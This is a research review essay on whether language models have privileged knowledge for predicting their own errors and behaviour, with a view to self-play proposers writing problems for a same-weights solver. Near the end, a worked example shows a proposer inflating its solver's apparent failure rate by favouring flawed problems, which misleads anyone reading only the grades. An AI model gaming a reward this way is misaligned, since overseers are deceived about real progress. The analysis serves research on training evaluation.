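Llama had no advantage over Qwen in predicting Llama's own success from the question. The AUROCs were close, at 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen, where a predictor that never varies its answer scores 0.5. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the two models' accuracies were also close, at 77.6% and 78.2%, but this is weaker evidence. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU correctly, so a predictor that predicted success on every question would be about as accurate as either model.

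Qwen predicted its own errors better than Llama did, by 0.031, but it also predicted Llama's errors slightly better than Llama did, by 0.006. The difference, 0.025, is the own-solver advantage, which self-prediction might explain. The same calculation on two pairs of smaller models in the paper gives 0.018 and 0.010. All three values are positive, but they are about as large as the noise. The paper has two separate AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own errors from the question, 0.719 and 0.730. If repeating one training run can move a score by 0.011, a value calculated from four scores can easily reach 0.02 by chance.

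### Why it matters whether the predictor sees the answer

When the prompt includes the response, the predictor's task is closer to grading an answer, which is easier if it knows the right one. Qwen, which scored 83.5% on MMLU, knows more of the right answers than Llama. It was better than Llama at judging both models' responses, and its lead was larger on Llama's. In such a comparison, a difference in general knowledge could hide a real advantage in self-knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, a 2026 study of other kinds of behaviour, likewise found that success depended at least as much on the predictor's general capability as on whether it was predicting itself.

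Hiding the response makes the test fairer, because a predictor that knows the right answer can no longer use it to check what the other model wrote. It also puts the predictor closer to a proposer's position. The test still isn't perfectly even, because a stronger model may be better at judging how hard a question is, whichever model answers it.

The results with responses visible also suggest that a model can be relatively poor at judging its own answers. Repeating the subtraction on the last column of the table gives −0.033, and the smaller pair of Qwen and Llama models gives −0.028. One plausible reason is that a model that has learned a wrong fact will write it in its answer and then mark that answer correct. Another model may have learned something different, and the disagreement is a sign that one of them is wrong.

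*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared two ways of finding a target model's wrong answers to 500 MMLU questions. One sampled the target 100 times and measured how often it repeated its most common answer. The other checked whether two larger models from different families gave the same answer as the target. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.70 with repeated sampling and 0.82 with the larger models. The larger models also did better for three of the other four targets, though not for Phi-3-mini. Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes consistently, so even the brute-force proposer would overlook them.

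### The same comparison without training

Fine-tuning could hide a model's advantage in predicting its own errors, since 10,000 marked examples might teach another model enough to catch up. Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested five models with four to eight billion weights without fine-tuning them. Each model predicted the success of all five, including itself. AUROCs above 0.8 suggest that the predictors had access to the responses.

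Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every target, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84, and its lowest score was on its own responses. Gemma3-4B scored 0.59 on its own responses and between 0.63 and 0.74 on the other models'. Mistral-7B scored highest on its own responses, at 0.63, but all four other models predicted its errors better than that. After subtracting each predictor's average skill and each target's average predictability, self-predictions scored about 0.01 lower than expected.

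This grid makes it unlikely that fine-tuning erased a large advantage. It is weaker evidence about forecasts made from the question alone, because general knowledge helps so much when the forecaster can see a response.

### One predictor trained on eight models' records

Xiao and colleagues found that adding other models' graded responses to the training data helps a good deal in predicting a model's errors. They trained one Qwen3-8B model on the graded MMLU responses of eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself, and compared it with eight copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one target's responses. If a model's inside knowledge were important for predicting its errors, the other models' responses should have helped little.

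The predictor trained on all eight records did better for every target, with an average AUROC of 0.866 against 0.825. Adding the other models' records also helped Qwen3-8B predict its own errors, raising its AUROC from 0.835 with its own record alone to 0.867 with all eight.

Part of the gain came from extra training, because the combined predictor saw eight times as many examples as each predictor it was compared with. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor until more training stopped helping, the lead for Llama3.1-8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

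Further tests on Llama3.1-8B show where the rest may come from. Each figure in the table is an AUROC.

| What the predictor sees | Trained on Llama's record | Trained on eight records |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The combined predictor did better even when it was given only the question. One model's result is a poor measure of a question's difficulty, because a weak model can guess correctly and a strong one can make a mistake. Results from eight models are a much better measure, and most of what makes a question hard for one model makes it hard for another. When responses are included, the combined predictor also gets more training in comparing answers with what Qwen3-8B has already learned, and the wording of a response provides further clues.

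The target's identity contributed less. When Xiao and colleagues removed the target's name from the prompts that showed the chosen letter, the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, still above the 0.810 of the predictor trained on Llama alone. The combined predictor was not trained on Phi-3-mini's record, but it scored 0.876 on that model, while a predictor trained on that record scored 0.853.

The combined predictor transferred less well between subjects than between models. After training on MMLU, it ranked trivia questions as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its stated probabilities were much less accurate. Results from other solvers could therefore be a useful substitute for results from a proposer's own solver, as long as they are on similar problems.

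### What models report about themselves

These predictors learned from records. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* instead tested 20 commercial and open models without such training. Each model gave a yes-or-no judgement on whether it could answer each question in six sets, which covered facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

For seven pairings of a model with a set of questions, the model's own forecast was the share of "yes" answers it gave when asked 20 times whether it would succeed. The group's forecast was the average of one judgement from each model in the study. The group's forecast predicted the model's success better in six pairings and was practically tied with the model's own in the seventh. On general-knowledge questions, for example, Claude 3 Haiku's own forecast had an AUROC of 0.62 and the group's had 0.75. On scientific programming, Llama 3.1-70B's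 had 0.59 and the group's had 0.66.

Averaging many models' judgements cancels out some of their mistakes, so this result doesn't show that any single other model would have done as well. A separate analysis in the same paper compares models in pairs. Suppose Claude judges that it can answer a question and Gemini judges that it cannot. If these judgements reflect each model's own abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions.

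The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in success and 1 when they match perfectly. The correlation was 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.03 for olympiad mathematics, and it disappeared between models of similar accuracy. On another set of maths problems, it was 0.07 and persisted between equally accurate models, but it was concentrated in pairs where only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning models often solved the problem before judging whether they could solve it, which is the brute-force method.

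The models' shared sense of difficulty was also least useful on questions where the models disagreed. On general knowledge, models' confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with their accuracy. This fell to 0.23 when the researchers dropped the questions on which nearly all models agreed, either in their confidence or in their results. For the maths set, it fell from 0.21 to zero. This matters for a proposer because a learnability reward favours problems that a solver sometimes gets right, and many of those are probably questions on which models disagree.

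### How agreement between models can hide inside knowledge

Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons on ordinary test sets can miss privileged knowledge even when it exists. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of the questions, so one model can predict the other's success by estimating its own.

Imagine that a target T and an outsider E answer the same 100 questions, with these results:

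| | T right | T wrong |
|---|---|---|
| E right | 50 | 10 |
| E wrong | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 questions. Suppose E's activations perfectly predict whether E will succeed but contain nothing specific to T. A probe trained on them to predict T's success will learn to predict E's success, since that gives the right answer for T 80% of the time. Its AUROC is about 0.79.

Suppose that T's activations contain an imperfect signal of T's success. The signal correctly identifies 80% of T's successes and 80% of its failures, and is equally reliable whether or not E agrees with T. A probe that reads this signal has an AUROC of 0.80. On the full set, the two probes look equally good, although only T's activations carry private information about T.

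On the 20 questions where the models disagree, T's probe still has an AUROC of 0.80, but E's probe has an AUROC of 0. T succeeds exactly where E fails on these questions, so E's probe gets every prediction wrong.

Real models are less extreme, but they share much of this information. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a signal of correctness transferred between models' activations in 78 of 91 pairs, though predictions based on it were only 3.2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. The overlap may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more. Xiao and colleagues tested on all questions together, so agreement between models may have hidden some inside knowledge.

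### Probes on questions where the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on five question sets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotPotQA test factual recall. HotPotQA normally comes with documents, but the researchers left them out so that the models had to rely on memory. The other two sets are MATH, which contains competition maths problems, and GSM1K, which contains school-level ones.

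For each target model, the researchers compared a self-probe, trained on the target's own activations, with external probes, trained on the activations of the other two models and an embedding model of similar size. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search and doesn't answer questions. The researchers trained a probe at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs across layers.

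They trained the probes on all kinds of questions but tested them only on disagreements. Training only on disagreements would have created a shortcut for the outsider. In the example, T is always right when E is wrong on those questions, so a probe could learn to reverse E's signal and score a perfect 1.0 without any information specific to T.

The table shows the self-probe's lead over the best external probe, in AUROC. Each range covers the three factual sets or the two mathematical ones.

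| Target | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Maths, all questions | Maths, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On all factual questions together, only Gemma's self-probe had a clear lead. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors, so this lead probably reflects richer activations in general. On questions where the models disagreed, the self-probe had a statistically significant lead in all nine combinations of target model and factual question set. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks gave the same pattern.

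Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This figure is the self-probe's lead in AUROC divided by the gap between the best outsider's AUROC and a perfect score, or (self − outsider) / (1 − outsider). For Gemma on TriviaQA, the lead is 0.034 and the ratio is 6.8%, which imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outsider and 0.53 for the self-probe. The same calculation puts the self-probes between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 across the nine cases, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

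The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B as both a target and an outsider. When it was the target, its self-probe led on disagreements by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotPotQA, but not on Mintaka or in mathematics. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to small models, although a model with 32 billion weights is still small next to the largest systems.

### Do disagreements reveal knowledge or handicap outsiders?

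Low scores on the disagreements are to be expected, because selecting those questions removes most of the information about general difficulty. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a model's odds of answering a question correctly equal its ability a divided by the question's difficulty d. On a question where T and E disagree, the odds that T is the one who got it right are

(a_T / d) / (a_E / d) = a_T / a_E.

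The difficulty cancels out, so a predictor given only the exact difficulty of each question would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the disagreements. Real questions don't follow this formula exactly, but it explains why a probe can rank ordinary questions well and do little better than chance here. A probe that does beat chance is probably using something specific to the models involved.

The test's design may also put external probes at a disadvantage. An external probe learns from the full set that the target is more likely to succeed when the probe's own model does. The researchers then test it only where that pattern is reversed. In the worked example, the self-probe's lead rises from 0.01 to 0.80, though neither model has gained or lost any information. Some real external probes seem to be affected, since the published figures imply that the best external AUROC was slightly below 0.5 in a couple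 of cases.

Ashuach and colleagues answer a related objection about distribution shift, meaning that the test questions differ systematically from the training questions. The objection is that disagreements may simply be harder, or lie close to the limit of what the models can do, and that this happens to favour self-probes. Ashuach and colleagues reply that a general shift of this kind should hurt both types of probe similarly, whereas the external probes lost more. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the questions are just harder, but it doesn't answer the handicap objection, because if that objection is right, external probes should lose more.

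The data contain better replies to the handicap objection. The embedding model answers no questions, so its probe cannot be tracking that model's own success. The self-probes also beat this probe on factual disagreements. The handicap cannot explain that result, though the embedding model may just be a poorer source of information about questions.

Mathematics is also informative here. If testing on disagreements automatically favoured self-probes, they should win on maths problems as well. MATH has the most disagreement of the five sets, at 28%, with more than 2,500 disputed problems for each pair of models, and there the self-probes trailed slightly. (GSM1K has only 142 to 216 disputed problems per pair, so its results are much less precise.)

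The external probe has this handicap only if the outsider's activations carry information about the outsider's own success, beyond what makes a question hard for every model. This is the same kind of private signal that Ashuach and colleagues look for in the target. Their result is therefore decent evidence that private signals about factual recall exist. But the size of the self-probe's lead overstates the value of the target's private signal, because it combines the benefit to the self-probe with the harm to the external one.

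A cleaner test would use the full set of questions instead of selecting them by outcome. Researchers could train one probe on the outsider's activations and another on both models' activations, then compare the two. In the worked example, adding T's signal would raise the AUROC from 0.79 to about 0.89, assuming the errors in the two signals are independent. That gain would reveal the private information without putting the outsider at a disadvantage.

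### Recalling a fact and working out an answer

On factual questions, Ashuach and colleagues found that the self-probe had almost no lead in the early layers, which mostly process wording and grammar. The lead became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers they probed, and grew from there. This fits other research that places fact recall in the middle layers, so the self-probe may be picking up signs of whether the model has found the fact it needs. Averaging over all layers dilutes the lead. At the best layer for each probe, with Qwen3-32B among the outsiders, Gemma's lead on TriviaQA disagreements was 0.081. For mathematics, no depth gave a consistent advantage.

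This difference makes sense because two models of equal ability can differ in which facts they recall. Whether a model can recall who directed an obscure film depends on how often the film appeared in its training text and how well the model learned the fact. The attempt to recall it can also begin while the model is still processing the question. Success on a long calculation depends more on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model, and on errors in later steps, which no probe can detect in advance.

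Even on factual questions, an outsider can predict most of what is predictable about a model's errors. In another test, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the activations these produced. On the factual sets, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their performance above chance. Familiar subjects are easier, and an outsider can usually tell which subjects are familiar. MATH gave a similar result, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the level of a problem. On GSM1K the probes fell to chance, since nouns such as "savings account" don't indicate how complicated the sum is. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly found that, after controlling for clues in the question, the model's own state contributed much less to predicting false answers than earlier work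 had reported.

The model may not use the remaining private signal to judge its own performance. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) draws a comparison with sentiment analysis, where a model uses its hidden states to label a film review as positive, but nobody concludes that it is monitoring them. The pairwise results on stated confidence fit this distinction between using hidden states and monitoring them. On general knowledge, where probes found a small private signal, differences in stated confidence between models barely predicted which would do better.

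### Proposers that write mathematics and code

This evidence gives little reason to expect that a proposer that writes maths problems will benefit from sharing weights with its solver. A different model with the same record of the solver's results should predict the solver's failures about as well, and a stronger one may predict them better.

The evidence is less certain for code, which Ashuach and colleagues did not test. Xiao and colleagues tested database queries and again found that a predictor trained on several models' records beat one trained on the target's alone, but none of the targets they reported there was predicting its own errors. In the comparison of stated confidence on scientific programming, the group did better than the model itself for one model. No study here compares self-probes with external probes on programs like those of the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

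Tracing a program resembles calculation, which suggests that a shared-weight proposer is unlikely to have an advantage. But programming also involves recall. A solver may fail to recall what a library function does with an empty list, or recall the wrong rule for negative remainders. If the private signal is about recalling facts, a shared-weight proposer might have a slight advantage in finding these gaps.

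The gain would be slight even in the best case. The proposer described earlier drafts 100 problems, half of which its solver would fail, and keeps 25. If the solver and an outsider would disagree on all 100, the largest of the layer-averaged leads, an AUROC of 0.53 instead of 0.50, would add about one failure to the 25. On an ordinary mixture of problems, the expected gain is close to zero.

Shared weights look most useful for factual recall, which is also poorly suited to self-play. Running Python can produce the correct answers to questions about a program, but it cannot verify who directed an obscure film.

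## Do models have inside knowledge of their other behaviour?

Models seem to have inside knowledge of some of their own behaviour, but mostly of short, arbitrary choices, such as which word they would write next. Their advantage over other models in predicting their own behaviour tends to shrink or disappear when responses are long, when most models behave alike, or when the other model is a close relative. When a solver fails a long reasoning problem, its response is long, and other models often fail the problem too. So this evidence makes it only slightly more plausible that a proposer with the same weights knows where its solver will fail.

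### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the design that later studies copy or dispute. They asked models hypothetical questions about their own responses. For example, they showed a model the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the second character of the country it would write next. In a separate conversation, the model continued the list. If it wrote "Togo", the right prediction was "o". Asking for a property of the response stops the model from ignoring the hypothetical and continuing the list. The model also had to predict at once, without written reasoning, so it could not draft a continuation and read off the letter.

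Binder and colleagues trained one model, M1, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour. They then had both models predict M1's behaviour on sets of tasks left out of the training. If the models rely only on the training examples, M1 should not consistently predict better than M2. The table shows how often each model was right.

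| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model does. Applying the own-solver subtraction to these accuracies gives (48.5 − 36.6) − (31.8 − 49.4) = 29.5 percentage points, or about 15 points per model. This effect is large, unlike the difference for correctness on exam questions, which was about the size of the noise. In a separate analysis, more data did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, led by only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

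The choice of tasks probably explains much of why these results differ from those on exam questions. Binder and colleagues picked tasks on which models respond differently. GPT-4o can't work out from "Laos, Peru, Fiji" which country Llama would name, and there is no right answer for both to find. On exam questions, an outsider can predict fairly well how a model will do by judging the question.

M1's training examples gave only its most likely response to each prompt, but it also learned to predict roughly how often it would give other responses when sampled repeatedly. On one task, continuing a list of animals, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error in these frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. A proposer needs to make a similar forecast of its solver's pass rate, but for a whole solution instead of one letter.

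### Predictions that follow a changing model

A proposer that had only memorised facts about its solver would soon be out of date. Binder and colleagues tested whether self-predictions keep up when a model changes. They trained the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. This training included no hypothetical questions. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had shifted towards the new behaviour, but nearly two-thirds of them were still wrong.

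Guo, Ruis and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect in *Introspective Coupling* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". The training labels described the original model, but training shifted the model's behaviour, so some labels became wrong. On test questions where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral verdicts and 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

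This happened only when Guo and colleagues penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the original model better. The researchers also copied activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 when the model was trained with the penalty and at 0.53 when it was trained without it. Training apparently led the model to explain its answer using much of the same computation that produces it.

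A proposer would need to reuse the solver's computation in much the same way. Its reward always comes from the current solver, so what it learns is at least fairly up to date. But the prompts in this experiment contained the whole question, so the network processed the same text when explaining as when answering, whereas a proposer starts without that text.

### Long responses and copies of the same model

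When Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own longer responses, the models did no better than a rule that always guesses the most common outcome. The features were the sentiment of a film review, the name of the main character in a story, and the length of a response.

Binder and colleagues suggest an explanation they call self-simulation. The network may first work out internally what it would write, then use its later layers to extract the property in the question. It has enough layers to do this for one word but not for a film review, because each word of the review depends on the words before it and takes a new pass through the network to produce. Long solutions to maths problems have the same structure.

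Self-prediction training also did not clearly improve models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves. This matters because a shared-weight proposer has to anticipate what another run of its own network will do. But the training covered only simple properties of responses, so the result leaves open whether direct practice would help.

### Predicting a conclusion without writing out the reasoning

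*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-simulation" differently, to mean a model writing out its response and then reading off the answer. Naphade and colleagues reserve "introspection" for cases where the model computes a property of its behaviour directly, and they forbid written reasoning to prevent self-simulation. The same distinction separates a proposer that foresees a failure from the brute-force proposer.

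One of their tests asked a model to predict the outcome of its own longer reasoning. They used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, on which three other models disagreed. The model first reasoned through each dilemma ten times and gave a probability for each action. In separate prompts without reasoning, it gave an immediate verdict and forecast what it would conclude after reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate verdicts were.

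So a model may have some information beforehand about where its reasoning will lead. But this comparison uses two answers from the same model and includes no outside predictor. GPT-5.2 might only have general information about how reflection tends to change anyone's verdict, for example by making it less extreme. Naphade and colleagues did compare models with one another, and found that across their tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (P = 0.021). However, the other models had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from, and with one they might have predicted it just as well.

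In another of their tests, one run of a model writes ten clues to a secret word and a fresh run has to guess it. This also tests coordination with a copy, but clear clues would be enough to succeed, and nearly every model scored above 90%, so there is little room to detect an advantage from shared weights.

### The dispute over hints and explanations

The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats privileged access as a hypothesis with evidence on both sides. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can predict how changes to a prompt would affect its answers. A proposer with this ability could add a misleading detail to a problem and predict that its solver would answer wrongly.

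Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would influence Llama's answer. Llama showed no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. It was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Llama could still have a small advantage that doesn't show in these results because GPT-4o is the stronger model.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that Qwen3-8B could be trained to predict its own behaviour much better than another model could. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained both models to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's 58.1%. Before training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time, so any inside knowledge it had was of little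 use without training.

Part of that lead could come from general skill, because Qwen is the stronger model. Li and colleagues also tested Llama as the target, on a different task. They gave each model a direction in Llama's activations and asked what kind of text activates it. Llama's descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen's scored 70.3, so the stronger model does not always do better.

In August 2026, the researchers behind *Would this change your answer?* reached the opposite conclusion with Qwen3-8B and an instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script that contained this function:

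`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake once in 30 attempts. The original names had apparently caused it to misinterpret the arithmetic.

A proposer that knew its own weaknesses would exploit ones like this. To test whether models have inside knowledge of such effects, the researchers trained Qwen and Llama on 23,944 examples each, once about themselves and once about the other model. They then asked the models whether particular edits would change the behaviour of the target, the model they had been trained to predict, using about 1,400 to 1,500 new cases per target. For both targets, the other model did as well as the target itself.

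The researchers offer two possible reasons why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. The advantage may be fragile, or a varied set of behaviours may require more data because both models must learn the target's general habits before inside knowledge helps. The second explanation fits poorly with another of Li and colleagues' results, in which self-knowledge helped most when data were scarce. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score at describing its own activations, while Qwen reached only 35% of its lower final score. But describing activations is a very different task from predicting the effects of edits. The August study also differed in showing both predictors the target's full response, which may have given the outsider much of what it needed.

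The result can also depend on which outside model is used for comparison. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* trained models to predict how likely an edit was to change an answer. Qwen could beat Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour, but a self-prediction advantage did appear on the same task with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Even frontier models can fail to predict a simple effect of this kind on their own answers. In one example from the same paper, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school maths problem whose answer is 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Shown both versions and asked whether their answer would change, both models predicted that it would not. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

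### Explanations and sampling temperature

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations reveal how it makes decisions. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would decide about a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

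(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, so the replacements gave nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Some models could also draw on reasoning they had written before answering. The Gemma models, which had no such reasoning, showed the smallest difference.

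These outsiders did not learn from a record of the target's decisions. The lead therefore shows that a model's explanations contain some information about its own criteria. It does not establish privileged knowledge as defined earlier, because a well-informed outsider might have the same information.

Song and colleagues tested whether models could report their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature.

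Other models judged the same sentences about as well as the models that wrote them. But none of the models beat guessing, so the comparison could hardly have revealed an advantage. Temperature is also a difficult test of self-knowledge because software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities for the next word. The network could detect it only indirectly, from words in the text to which it had given low probability, so failure at this task is weak evidence about what a model can learn from its own weights.

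### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the model predicts | Does the outsider learn from the target's record? | Lead for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short response | Yes | Large |
| Binder and colleagues | Effect of a hint or follow-up | Yes | None |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of a hint on a one-letter answer | Yes | Large |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Effect of an edit on a written response | Yes | None |
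| Naphade and colleagues | Several kinds of behaviour | No | Positive on average |
| Mayne and colleagues | A yes-or-no decision, through an explanation | No | Small |
| Song and colleagues | Sampling temperature | No | None |

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the pattern, since trained models appear on both sides, but it does affect what a lead means. Without training, a model may have inside knowledge that it cannot yet express, and an outsider may lack facts that the target's record would supply. Among the studies that trained both models on that record, the two large leads come from very short responses. Response length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Binder and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues even about hints.

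*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to Binder and colleagues' conclusion. Models predict other models better the more alike they are, and a model is most like itself. The critics found no additional benefit from being the same model. Li and colleagues' results fit this, since Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, described the target's activations as well as the target did, scoring 77.0 against 76.2. A proposer that shares its solver's weights could therefore predict the solver's failures better than an unrelated model could, but no better than a closely related one.

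A model can only have inside knowledge of behaviour that differs between models. *Strangers to Themselves* estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model. The share was about 97% in some tests of whether agents follow policies, but only about 4% in tests of which academic subjects a model finds hard. Other models' average results had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's accuracy across subjects, compared with 0.43 for the model's own predictions, even though it had seen the exact questions. A proposer that targets its solver's weak subjects would therefore find almost nothing specific to that solver, although models may differ more on individual questions than on whole subjects.

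### What resembles failure on a long reasoning problem

Self-prediction failed on Binder and colleagues' film reviews and stories, which resemble long solutions in length. GPT-5.2's dilemmas resemble long solutions in another way, because the model had to predict the result of reasoning it had not yet done. But a dilemma has only two options and no correct answer, and reasoning about it may only refine a first impression, whereas a single late mistake can change the answer to a long calculation.

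The edited prompts in *Would this change your answer?* are perhaps the best match for a proposer that writes programs, because they include errors in reading code, the responses are full-length, and the outsider has the same record. The study found that the model had no advantage over the outsider.

Binder and colleagues point out that correctness also depends on the truth, to which a model has no direct access. The model with the wrong treaty date, for instance, could predict its answer perfectly and still not know that it was wrong. But a model that predicts it would give several conflicting answers can infer that some would be wrong, since at most one of them can be right. A learnability reward favours problems with such mixed results, so forecasting its own responses would help a proposer most on these problems.

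That help is most plausible when the solver has to answer immediately. A solver asked for the output of a short program without written reasoning might give two numbers similar probabilities, and a proposer with the same weights might detect this once it has written the program. If the solver can reason for several pages first, the proposer would have to predict the conclusion of that reasoning, and the dilemmas are the only hint so far that a model can do this.

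## Can a model write valid problems that it then fails?

Language models do write valid problems that they then fail, but mostly by accident. When researchers ask for such a problem directly, models tend to write one that is too easy. They do much better after seeing how a solver answers a few questions, but that improvement comes from feedback rather than inside knowledge. The largest experiment of this kind mostly has models write problems for other solvers, so it tests how well a model can tailor problems to a given solver but provides very little evidence about whether the model has an advantage when it is the solver.

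### From scoring a problem to finding one

A forecast scores a finished problem, but a proposer has to find a valid problem that its solver is unlikely to solve. It could draft many problems and keep those with the lowest forecast chance of success, as in the earlier example. But real failures may be rarer than in that example, and a low forecast may only mean that the draft is broken.

Suppose that a solver fails 20% of a proposer's valid drafts, and that a forecast flags 70% of the drafts the solver will fail and 30% of those it will solve. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the forecast has an AUROC of about 0.77, better than most forecasts that models have stated about themselves. Out of 1,000 valid drafts, it flags 140 of the 200 failures and 240 of the 800 successes, so only 140 of the 380 flagged drafts, or 37%, are failures. By choosing only flagged drafts, the proposer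 nearly doubles the share of its problems that the solver fails, but the solver still gets most of them right.

Now suppose one draft in ten is flawed, with a wrong answer key or no single answer. Suppose also that the forecast flags all of these drafts and the grader marks the solver wrong on every one.

| Type of draft | Drafts | Flagged | Flagged and marked as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, solver fails | 180 | 126 | 126 |
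| Valid, solver succeeds | 720 | 216 | 0 |
| Flawed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 442 | 226 |

The solver now appears to fail 226 of the 442 flagged drafts, or 51%. Among the valid flagged drafts, it still fails 126 of 342, or 37%. The apparent failure rate rose only because the proposer started to write some invalid problems, but someone who looked only at the marks would conclude that it had become better at finding weaknesses.

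Assuming that the forecast flags every flawed draft is extreme, but a tendency to flag them is realistic. A vague question leaves a model unsure what to answer, so a low forecast is right. Further selection makes the problem worse. If a second, independent forecast with the same accuracy is applied to the 442 flagged drafts, about 88 real failures, 65 successes and all 100 flawed drafts remain. More than half of the apparent failures are then flawed drafts.

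For some kinds of question, one flawed draft in ten is a realistic, or even low, estimate. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, write multiple-choice questions about sarcastic or playful comments on Chinese social media. Human reviewers kept 69% of the 6,395 drafts unchanged, repaired 5% and rejected 26%. Their reasons included invented details and questions with more than one defensible answer, though they also rejected some sound questions for being too simple. Interpreting a joke leaves more room for dispute than arithmetic does, so the rate of flawed drafts may be lower for maths or code.

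A proposer can skip the filtering and try to write a hard problem in a single attempt. But making the problem harder also makes it more difficult to keep valid, because each added step or condition gives both the solver and the proposer another chance to make a mistake.

### Questions written to fit a given answer

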